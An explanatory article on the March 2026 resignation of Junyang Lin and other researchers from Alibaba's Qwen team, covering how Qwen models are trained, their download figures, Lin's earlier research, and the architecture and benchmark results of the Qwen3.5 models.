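# The departure of Junyang Lin and other Qwen researchers from Alibaba in March 2026

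## What is Qwen, and who at Alibaba was responsible for it?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba launched it in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen, and by early 2026 it was the most downloaded family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 4 March 2026 Junyang Lin, the technical lead of the team that trained the models, announced that he was leaving, and several of his colleagues left around the same time.

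Public documents reveal little about the team's inner workings. Most accounts are based on reporting by two Chinese outlets, LatePost and 36Kr, which relied heavily on unnamed sources. LatePost's report appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, and KrASIA publishes translated and adapted articles from 36Kr.

### How a model like Qwen is made

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen3 models of April 2025, which range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

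Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. For Qwen3, the team repeated this over about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Roughly the first 30 trillion gave the models general knowledge. Another 5 trillion had a greater share of science, mathematics and code, and a final portion of long documents increased the length of text the models could handle from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

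Part of that text came from the team's own earlier models. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as words, extracted text from PDF documents, and two others specialised in mathematics and code generated textbooks, exercises and programs. Both methods produced trillions of tokens. Work on images, mathematics and code therefore contributed directly to the next text model, which is relevant to the dispute over how to organise the team.

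A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a dependable assistant. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages, the first of which used a small set of worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For this stage the team used only 3,995 problems, whose answers could be checked automatically. Over 170 training steps, the biggest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

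In the third stage, the model learned to answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The fourth stage was a second round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using software tools. Many of these tasks have no single right answer, which makes scoring harder. The team used fixed rules where it could. For other tasks, it had another model compare the answer with a reference, or trained a separate model on human preferences to score it.

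The team mostly skipped all this for the smaller models, and instead trained them to imitate the outputs of the large ones. This technique, called distillation, needed about a tenth of the chip time. The small models account for much of Qwen's popularity.

An infrastructure team builds and maintains the software that spreads a training run over many chips, keeps the run going when hardware fails, and generates answers quickly enough for reinforcement learning. The team's work largely determines how many experiments everyone else can run. According to LatePost's account in Geopolitechs, the Qwen team depended mainly on PAI, Alibaba Cloud's general AI platform, until the middle of 2025, and then began to build its own infrastructure team.

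### What Alibaba gives away

Releasing a model's weights means publishing its trained parameters as files, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Alibaba and most of the press call this "open source". In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely developers use such models, Lambert and Brand (2026) consider "open-weight" more precise, because it covers any published weights, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses about the training. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

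Qwen's open models appeal to outsiders because Alibaba has already paid for the pre-training. Alibaba Cloud cites researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington who used Qwen to develop a strong model for under $50. A model that others make in this way is called a derivative model. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and sells access to them.

### From Tongyi Qianwen to a billion downloads

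Tongyi Lab, the research laboratory behind the Qwen models, dates from late 2022. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reports that Alibaba moved the language and vision teams of its older research institute, the DAMO Academy, into Alibaba Cloud at that time. Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 and released the first open weights in August. The August release made Alibaba the first big Chinese technology company to release its own large language model to the public, according to eHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026).

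Meta's Llama was the standard choice for developers at that time. Lambert and Brand place the turning point at the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. They track downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The share of new derivative models based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads only in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

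Other totals in circulation look inconsistent until one asks what they count:

| Date | Downloads | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 325 million | Lambert and Brand | Language models on Hugging Face |
| Autumn 2025 | over 600 million | Alibaba Cloud | No platform named |
| January 2026 | 700 million | Qwen team, in eHangzhou | Hugging Face |
| February 2026 | over 1 billion | Alibaba | No platform named |
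| March 2026 | 942 million | Lambert and Brand | Language models on Hugging Face |

The January figure fits the independent count well. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's downloads in February alone at 153.6 million, which implies a total of a little under 790 million at the end of January. The one billion figure probably came from Alibaba, since it appears in the company's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) with a figure of more than 200,000 derivative models, and Caixin printed the same two figures a month later. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Alibaba adds downloads from other sites, mainly its own platform ModelScope. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives that reason for a similar gap in August.

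The number of derivative models also depends on what is included. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family, and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Even by the narrower count, Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

None of these figures measures the number of users. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, and automated test systems make such requests repeatedly, so downloads can overstate use. They can also understate it, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Repeated requests inflate the counts for small models most, and Qwen's lead depends heavily on small models. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from six competing organisations combined, including OpenAI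 and Mistral.

The ranking was different on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies and counts the tokens they process. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models there in January 2026, with shares of 31.1% and 27.2%. So Qwen dominated as a base to build on, but it was much less clear that developers preferred it when they wanted a large model to do a job.

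### Why a cloud company publishes its models

In Dubai in February 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, explained how the company makes money from giving models away. A firm that only makes models has trouble earning anything from the free ones, but Alibaba also rents out computers. Tsai said it earns money when customers train and run their models on its cloud. The previous autumn, Eddie Wu, the group's chief executive, had spoken of making Qwen the "operating system of the AI era".

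KrASIA describes how Qwen's free models led to sales for Alibaba Cloud. Early releases brought quick feedback from developers, which the team used to improve the next version. The wide choice of sizes let companies and universities find a model that suited them, and some later put their models into regular service and bought related services from Alibaba Cloud. Familiarity with Qwen may also help. The editors of *Fortune*, whom Alibaba Cloud quotes, expected developers who had trained on Qwen to become Alibaba Cloud customers.

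It is unclear how much money the open models bring in. Alibaba points to 34% growth in cloud revenue in the September quarter of 2025, but that figure covers customers who rent its computers for any reason and doesn't isolate the open models' contribution. KrASIA concedes that the return is hard to measure and notes that Meta has the same difficulty with Llama.

Customers who have Qwen's open weights can run them on a competitor's cloud or their own servers and pay Alibaba nothing. LatePost reported that some people inside the company had raised the concern that free models could undercut the sale of access to Qwen. ByteDance, whose Volcano Engine competes aggressively with Alibaba Cloud, kept its models closed. Open weights were a reasonable bet, but their value to Alibaba depended on other parts of the company turning Qwen's popularity into sales.

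### Who answered for what in early March 2026

Eddie Wu was chief executive of Alibaba Group. Below him, Jingren Zhou was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) describes a 5 March letter to staff in which the company confirmed that Zhou would continue to lead the lab.

The Qwen team was one of several groups in Tongyi Lab. Its leader, Junyang Lin, reported to Jingren Zhou, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). KrASIA reports that Qwen's core team had slightly more than 100 people and that all the lab's teams together had only a few hundred. The other teams included Wan (Tongyi Wanxiang in Chinese), which made models for generating images and video, and Bailing, which worked on speech.

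The Qwen team was unusual in how much of the model-building process it handled itself. It had its own people for pre-training, post-training and infrastructure, and it worked on text, images and code. Some of its work overlapped with that of neighbouring teams; for instance, it had built its own image generator. The reorganisation that Tongyi Lab was planning in early March would have broken up this integrated structure.

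Credit for the decision to publish the models is harder to assign. Insiders told Caixin that Jingren Zhou had defined the open-source strategy and that it was not Lin's alone. Former members of the model team told 36Kr that leaders including Lin and Chang Zhou, an earlier technical head of Alibaba's large models, had pushed for the strategy and carried it out. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and they are compatible, because Jingren Zhou, as chief technology officer, could have set a policy that others argued for and carried out.

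The Qwen app belonged to a different part of the company. Alibaba launched this consumer chatbot on 17 November 2025 and on 9 December merged two units into a new consumer business group to run it, as Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026) reports. Jia Wu (Wu Jia in many reports), a vice president of Alibaba, headed the group. It was also responsible for Quark (an AI assistant), a web browser, an online literature service and AI hardware, according to Dao Insights' *Alibaba moves to turn Qwen into an AI super app*.

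Much of the first news coverage confused the Qwen models with Alibaba's consumer apps. *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (Pan and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report of 4 March, called Lin the head of Alibaba's Qwen "model division", then gave user numbers for the mobile app. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026), published the same day, described Lin as the third senior executive to leave Alibaba's "artificial intelligence assistant" that year. The confusion is understandable because Alibaba had just put its models and consumer apps under the single name Qwen.

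When Alibaba regrouped its AI businesses on 16 March, its statement listed Tongyi Laboratory and Qwen as separate existing units, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). "Qwen" in that list can only sensibly mean the consumer business, since the model team was part of the laboratory. Lin led the model team and did not run the app, so the app's user numbers are a poor guide to what Alibaba lost when he resigned.

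## What had Junyang Lin built at Alibaba?

Junyang Lin, born in 1993, took a first degree in English and a master's in linguistics at Peking University, where he began to work on the overlap between language and computing, according to Caixin. He joined Alibaba's DAMO Academy as an algorithm engineer in 2019, straight from university, and first worked on language processing for search and recommendations. His early projects included KOBE, a system that wrote personalised product descriptions for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Junyang Lin*.

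Sources differ on whether Lin took charge of Qwen in 2022 or 2023. Caixin dates his appointment to late 2022, when Alibaba set up Tongyi Lab. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) names Chang Zhou as Qwen's former technical lead, so Lin may have run the project under Zhou at first. In 2025 Alibaba promoted Lin to P10, a senior technical rank. At 32, he was the youngest person in the company to hold it. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Lin called himself the team's "core maintainer".

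### M6: a very large model on few chips

Before Qwen, Lin worked mainly on models that combine images and text. In *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) set out to build the kind of large model for Chinese that already existed for English. They collected 60.5 million images and 292 gigabytes of text from encyclopedias, forums, web pages and product listings. They trained M6 to fill in missing stretches of text and caption images.

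They built it in two main sizes. The 10-billion-parameter version was "dense", which means that every parameter works on every token. For the 100-billion-parameter version they used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. In an ordinary layer, every token passes through the same block of computation. Each layer of the larger M6 had 1,024 such blocks, called experts, spread over many chips. A small "gating" network scored all the experts for each token, and only the one or two with the highest scores did any work. The layer's output was their weighted sum:

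y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's current representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ(x) is the weight the gating network gives that output. The sum covers only the chosen experts.

The model may send too many tokens to the same expert, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. The team therefore limited each expert to cN/m tokens, where N is the number of tokens in the batch, m is the number of experts and c is a multiplier, usually above 1 to leave some spare room. Surplus tokens skipped the experts in that layer and went on to the next layer.

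The 100-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as the dense model a tenth of its size, but got there in a third to half the time. The comparison was rough, because the dense model had a head start from earlier training on text. Still, the extra parameters had made training faster without making the model clearly better.

Human judges marked 74.7% of the dense model's answers to 200 questions about pictures as correct, compared with 66.8% for a baseline. Lin and colleagues also trained M6 on 1.8 million product titles and photographs from Taobao. It could then draw items that nobody sold, such as camouflage high heels.

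Later that year, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) scaled the design up to 10 trillion parameters in *M6-10T*, training it on 512 Nvidia V100 chips in about ten days. A model of that size would normally need far more memory than those chips have, so they trained it in two stages. At first, all the layers shared one set of parameters, which greatly reduced the memory needed. The team then copied that set into every layer and let the copies develop separately, moving some of the data into the computers' ordinary memory. In a trial with 1.4 billion parameters on 48 chips, the shared version processed 248 samples a second and the full version processed 48.

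The giant model predicted text better than its predecessor, which was about a tenth of the size. That result doesn't show whether the larger model was much more useful, and the more detailed tests used the small trial model. The paper is better evidence of skill in training models with limited hardware, which Lin's colleagues later praised in his leadership of Qwen.

### OFA: many tasks in one format

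Models for images and text often needed a separate component for each job, such as finding objects or answering questions. *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), short for "One For All", replaced these components by treating every job as the same task of turning one sequence into another. Lin was one of the paper's ten authors.

To find a tan car in a photograph, for example, OFA receives the photograph as a row of small patches, followed by a written question about which region the words "tan car" describe. Its vocabulary includes both pieces of words and "location tokens", which are numbered positions across and down the picture. It answers with four location tokens, such as 301, 495, 501 and 596. The first two mark the top left corner of a box around the car, and the last two mark the bottom right.

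During training, the software raises the probability of those four tokens just as it would for the next word in a sentence. The same method also works in reverse, with the box as input and a description as output. It can also produce pictures, using a 16-by-16 grid of code tokens to represent an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Wang and colleagues also tried a task that OFA had not been trained on. They gave it the box above and asked for the colour of the car inside, and it output "tan". For a car in a different box, it output "gray".

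OFA came in five sizes, from 33 million to 930 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million publicly available pairs of images and text. The largest version scored 82.0 on a standard test of answering questions about images, compared with 80.3 for SimVLM, a competing model trained on 1.8 billion pairs. OFA also set new records for captioning images and for locating objects in them from a description.

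Putting everything into one model had drawbacks. Training OFA to complete images made it better at generating them but slightly worse at captioning, where it scored 135.6 with that training and 136.3 without it. Small changes in the wording of an instruction could also drastically change its results.

### Chinese CLIP: search across words and pictures

Lin shared first authorship of *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) with two others. The paper found that CLIP, an OpenAI model, did poorly on Chinese product searches even with machine translation. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training makes their outputs more similar when a picture and a caption match and less similar when they don't, so a user can search pictures with words.

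They gathered around 200 million Chinese image-text pairs, mostly from two public collections, and built five models with 77 million to 958 million parameters. To save effort, they started from OpenAI's image network and an existing Chinese text network. They first froze the image network and trained the text network to match it. When progress stopped, they unfroze the image network so it could learn what pictures on Chinese websites look like.

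One of their tests used searches from Chinese shopping sites. Without training specifically for this test, a large Chinese CLIP model ranked the right picture first 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.7% for Wukong and 49.5% for R2D2, two earlier Chinese models of similar size. The biggest Chinese CLIP model reached 63.0%. Yang and colleagues released the models and code, as Wang and colleagues had done with OFA.

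### From Qwen to Qwen3

Qwen grew directly out of this work. Of the 25 names on the M6 paper, ten appear again on the first Qwen report, and so do eight of the ten on the OFA paper. Recode China AI describes Qwen as a side project at first, next to Alibaba's closed Tongyi Qianwen model. The team published a long technical report with each major generation:

| Model | Report | Pre-training tokens | Parameters | Best score on MATH |
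|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | September 2023 | up to 3 trillion | 1.8 to 14 billion | 24.8 |
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | 7 trillion | 0.5 to 72 billion | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | 18 trillion | 0.5 to 72 billion | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 0.6 to 235 billion | 71.8 |

MATH is a set of competition-style problems. The team reported the scores itself, and each is for the largest open-weight model in that report, tested before post-training. The models differ in size, so better training explains only part of the rise.

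*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented a good small model that was well short of the frontier, behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 66.3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 55.0 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 69.8 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The team had worked on how the model splits text into tokens, so that it needed fewer of them than its competitors in most languages. Fewer tokens make a model cheaper to run, which suited a family of models meant for many countries.

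According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the team tried relaxing its quality standard for training text, which enlarged the training set from 7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens. The resulting model was not significantly better, so they trained all but the smallest of the ordinary Qwen2 models on the 7-trillion-token set.

The team trained Qwen2.5 on well over 12 trillion tokens anyway, this time with better text. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), it used Qwen2 models to grade text in many languages and to write new material on mathematics and code. It also cut back on shopping, social media and entertainment pages, which are common on the web but often repetitive, and added more science and technology. The team expanded post-training as well, to over a million worked examples and about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers. Reinforcement learning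 followed, in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and a second model scored them.

Qwen2.5 made Qwen a serious competitor to Llama. Its 72-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a Llama model with 405 billion. After post-training, it scored 83.1 to Llama's 73.8 on MATH and 55.5 to 41.6 on a test of recent programming problems, but 71.1 to 73.3 on a harder version of MMLU. The team also brought back models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which it had left out of Qwen2, because these sizes suited users with limited hardware and few other developers offered them.

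Qwen3 doubled the training text again and raised the number of languages and dialects from 29 to 119. Each of its ordinary dense models roughly matched a Qwen2.5 model about twice its size. The largest Qwen3 was a mixture of experts, as M6 had been. It had 128 experts in each layer and used eight of them for each token, so only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters were active at a time.

### Thinking on request

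Users of earlier Qwen models had to choose between a chat model, which answered at once, and a reasoning model called QwQ, which worked through a problem first. Qwen3 put both modes into one model and let users switch between them. The team added this switch in the third stage of post-training, after the model had learned to reason. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the method.

The team trained the model on two kinds of examples. In "thinking" examples, the answer began with a block of reasoning, followed by the response. In "non-thinking" examples, the user's message included a short command to skip the reasoning, and the block was left empty. Because both kinds used the same format, a developer could switch off the reasoning by inserting an empty block before the model began to write. In long conversations, the team inserted several commands at random points and trained the model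 to follow the latest one. The reasoning examples came from the model's own good answers, so that the new training would disturb its existing skill as little as possible.

Users could also set a "thinking budget", a limit on the length of the model's reasoning. When the model reached the limit, the software stopped the reasoning and inserted a sentence saying that time was limited and the model had to answer now. The model then answered from its reasoning so far. The team had not trained it to answer from partial reasoning, but the ability appeared once it had learned both modes. Scores rose smoothly as the budget grew.

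Thinking mode makes a large difference on hard problems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 81.4 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with thinking and 31.0 without it. But merging the two modes brought back the trade-off that OFA had shown on a smaller scale. The last two stages of post-training lowered the model's AIME score in thinking mode from 83.8 to 81.4 and its programming score from 68.4 to 65.7, while raising its score on the team's own test of software tool use from 63.3 to 85.5. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss for the sake of versatility.

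### How much of the credit is Lin's?

Lin was a leading author from the start, but not the senior figure on the early papers. M6 lists him first, as one of three equal contributors, and M6-10T lists him and An Yang as joint first authors. Hongxia Yang was a corresponding author on both, usually the role of the person who answers for the work as a whole, and shared that role on M6 with Jie Tang of Tsinghua University. Recode China AI calls Hongxia Yang the architect of M6. OFA lists Lin fourth and Chang Zhou as the contact.

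The Qwen reports are less helpful. The "Qwen Technical Report" (Bai et al., September 2023) lists 48 authors in alphabetical order, including Lin, Chang Zhou and Jingren Zhou, and the contact address is again Chang Zhou's. That suggests Chang Zhou was still the senior technical figure at the time, whatever Lin's title was, but it doesn't show who made which decisions.

Chang Zhou later left for ByteDance, in 2024 according to Caixin and in early 2025 according to Recode China AI. Both dates are before Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so Lin's claim to credit is strongest for that generation. His claim is weaker for Qwen2.5, the release with which Qwen began to overtake Llama, because Chang Zhou left before it by Caixin's account and after it by Recode China AI's.

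Lin can't take sole credit for the decision to give the models away either, since insiders also named Jingren Zhou and Chang Zhou. The AI Engineer conference credits Lin, one of its speakers, with championing downloadable weights, a range of sizes, compressed versions and permissive licences, all of which made the models easy to adopt. Conferences have reason to flatter their speakers, but a team leader is well placed to make these choices.

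The strongest praise came from Qwen team members, who told 36Kr anonymously that Lin's leadership was "one of the key factors" in achieving results with far fewer resources than competitors had, according to Geopolitechs's English-language report. They spoke just after he resigned, when colleagues were upset and inclined to be generous, and the account gives no figures for those resources. A member of Tongyi Lab gave LatePost another explanation, saying that the Qwen team received little attention within the company before the AI boom of 2023 and so could improve its models with few interruptions.

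Both explanations can be true. On this evidence, Lin deserves a large share of the credit for running Qwen during its rise, but not sole credit for founding it. Recode China AI calls Qwen's change from an obscure side project to the world's most influential open model family his "defining achievement". That gives too little credit to Chang Zhou and the dozens of researchers who had worked together since M6.

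On his personal website, Lin describes his work mostly through his team's output. He selects six projects from 2025: the Qwen3 report, models for vision, coding and image generation, a reinforcement learning method and a study of attention mechanisms. He writes that useful intelligence depends on designing models together with their training methods and learning environments, and his team was organised on much the same principle.

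People close to Lin told LatePost that he tried to support his staff and encourage initiative and cohesion. He thought a good manager should be a "reasonable person" who has a small ego and doesn't expect to do everything alone. He also thought the most important duty of the leaders of smaller teams was to hire people better than themselves, and that anything less was "a failure". He was still advertising jobs on the team in late February 2026, days before he resigned.

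## What had Qwen released, and how fast was its app growing, just before the exits?

In the about two weeks before Lin resigned, his team released eight open-weight Qwen3.5 models. The largest came out on 16 February 2026, Lunar New Year's Eve, and Alibaba (2026) promised more within weeks. Three medium-sized models followed on 25 February, as Zhang and Xing reported for the business news site EqualOcean. Four small ones appeared on 2 March.

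| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | Mixture of experts |
| 25 February | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | Mixture of experts |
| 25 February | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | Mixture of experts |
| 25 February | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | all | Dense |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | all | Dense |
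| 2 March | Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | all | Dense |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | all | Dense |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | all | Dense |

Some press reports listed the smallest model as having 0.6 billion parameters, but the Qwen team announced it as 0.8 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026). The error probably comes from the previous generation, whose smallest model had 0.6 billion.

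Alibaba released all eight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, even the flagship, which it described as equal to its closed model, Qwen3-Max. It also sold a hosted version of the flagship, Qwen3.5-Plus, which had built-in tools and could take in a million tokens at once.

### Active and total parameters

The flagship uses the mixture-of-experts design that Lin had worked on since M6. According to Qwen's model page, it has 60 layers with 512 experts in each. The gating network selects ten of them for each token, and one more shared expert processes every token, so only about 4% of the parameters are active at a time, compared with 9% in the largest open-weight Qwen3.

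The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token needs, while the total number determines how much memory the model takes up, since any expert may be needed for the next token. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) lists the flagship's files at 807 gigabytes, and Qwen's sample commands spread the model over eight GPUs. A company with a large server can run it cheaply, but it is too large for almost any laptop, which is one reason the smaller models matter.

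### A memory that corrects itself

The bigger change from Qwen3 is in attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In standard attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. The model also has to keep a record, called the KV cache, of every earlier token.

Linear attention replaces that growing record with a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. In the simplest version, the model adds each token's information to what is already stored, and the entries eventually become hard to tell apart.

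Qwen3.5 uses a better version called Gated DeltaNet. The memory is a grid of numbers, S. Each token produces a key k, which acts as a label, and a value v, which is the information to store under it. The model first fades the old memory by a factor α, between 0 and 1. It looks up what the faded memory returns for the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes a fraction β of the difference back:

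S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

If the memory already returns the right value, the difference is zero and the model writes nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, sums this up as storing only the prediction error.

A fixed memory still can't hold every detail of a long document. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* describes how the Qwen team tested this problem in an earlier experimental model. Linear attention alone was fast but weak at recall, while standard attention alone was slow and needed a lot of computation. Using three Gated DeltaNet layers for every standard attention layer worked better than either alone. Qwen3.5 keeps that ratio, with 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 standard ones in the flagship, and 24 and 8 in the 4-billion-parameter model.

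*What Broke & Why* reports that three linear layers for each standard one is a good compromise, because equal numbers waste memory on the cache and seven to one loses too much recall. With three to one, the cache is about a quarter of its usual size.

Alibaba Cloud's release notes, *Qwen3.5*, put the flagship's output speed at 3.5 times that of the largest open-weight Qwen3 when the text is 32,000 tokens long, and at 7.2 times when it is 256,000. A fixed-size memory should make the advantage grow with the length of the text, as it does here. The sparser experts probably also account for some of the gain.

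In mainland China, Alibaba charged 0.8 yuan (about $0.12) per million input tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus. Alibaba said this was about one-eighteenth the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

The design also made the models harder to work with. The linear layers need special software, and *What Broke & Why* describes a training run that crashed because of it. Brand and Lambert (2026) warned in *Latest open artifacts (#19)* that the hybrid design could strain some open-source tools, and wondered how it would affect adoption of the small models. This was a real risk for Qwen, whose popularity depended on its models being easy to adapt.

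### One model for text and images

Qwen3.5 merged Alibaba's previously separate lines for text (Qwen3) and vision (Qwen3-VL). The team trained it on text, images and video together from pre-training onwards, an approach called early fusion, instead of adding vision to a finished text model. Every size accepts images and video but responds only in text.

Joint training can waste computing time because the vision and language parts of a model differ in size and need different ways of dividing the work among chips. The team let each part divide its work differently and overlapped their calculations. According to Alibaba Cloud, training on mixed data then ran almost as fast as training on text alone. Joint training also made language and vision researchers depend on the same training run, shortly before Tongyi Lab planned to put them in separate teams.

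The team credited most of the gains in post-training to greatly expanding reinforcement learning. It built harder and more varied tasks, many of which required the model to act as an agent and use tools over many steps. Such tasks vary widely in length, and chips can sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. The team therefore had some chips generate attempts while others updated the model. Together with other improvements, this made reinforcement learning three to five times faster.

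The first Qwen3 models could both answer quickly and reason, but in July 2025 the team went back to releasing separate models for each. Qwen3.5 combined the two modes in one model again, with reasoning on by default. It covers 201 languages and dialects, up from 119.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The team had published a long technical report with each earlier generation, but Qwen3.5 came with release notes and a promise to publish a report later. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* lists the vision component, the training data and the training methods among the things Alibaba did not disclose.

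### How it compared with its rivals

In February 2026, three Chinese start-ups, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, had released strong open-weight models within the previous three weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through the same ten evaluations and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The scores below come from its *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) and, for the two American models, *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

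| Model | Company | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | not public | not public | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | not public | not public | 51 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 47 |
| Qwen3.5 flagship | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 229 billion | 10 billion | 42 |
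| Largest open-weight Qwen3 (July 2025) | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | 29 |

Qwen3.5 was thus a big step forward for Alibaba. It ranked third among open-weight models and was much smaller than the two ahead of it. A different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, rates it more favourably. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the hosted version 147 points, the same as Z.ai's February model. The hosted version ranked 13th of the 158 models Epoch AI tracked when it was released, and has since fallen to 83rd of 242.

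Alibaba's own tests show where the model was strong. They leave out GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, which were only days old, and use Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 30.1 | 28.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
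| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 88.6 |
| OmniDocBench (reading documents) | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

Qwen3.5 was strongest in vision. It beat all three American models on 28 of 44 vision tests, by the count in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models*, but rarely did so on language tests.

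Some of Qwen3.5's wins depend on the test conditions. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, it scored 52.3 when it could run code and 43.3 when it couldn't, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7.

Qwen3.5's main weakness was a tendency to make things up. When it couldn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of saying that it didn't know, hardly better than Qwen3's 90%. On Artificial Analysis's wider measure of factual reliability, which also rewards correct answers, Qwen3.5 scored −32, compared with −11 for Kimi K2.5 and −1 for GLM-5.

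Brand and Lambert tried the models for several days and found them "a clear upgrade", better at following instructions and at working in many languages. Recode China AI called the hosted flagship ambitious but not the best open model available, and some people inside Alibaba reportedly considered Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". All of these views fit the scores. Qwen had improved a great deal in a year, but so had its rivals, and Alibaba no longer had the best Chinese open-weight model.

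### What impressed Elon Musk

On 2 March, the Qwen team posted on X about four small models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Elon Musk replied, praising their "impressive intelligence density", which presumably means how capable they are for their size. His comment was about these models only, not the flagship or the app. Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk praises Qianwen's new model intelligent density* (2026) reported on 3 March, the day before the news of Lin's departure, that Lin had publicly thanked Musk.

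Independent tests support the compliment. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter model scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, twice the score of the best competing model under 10 billion parameters. It also scored three points higher than the largest open-weight Qwen3, which is about 26 times its size. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.

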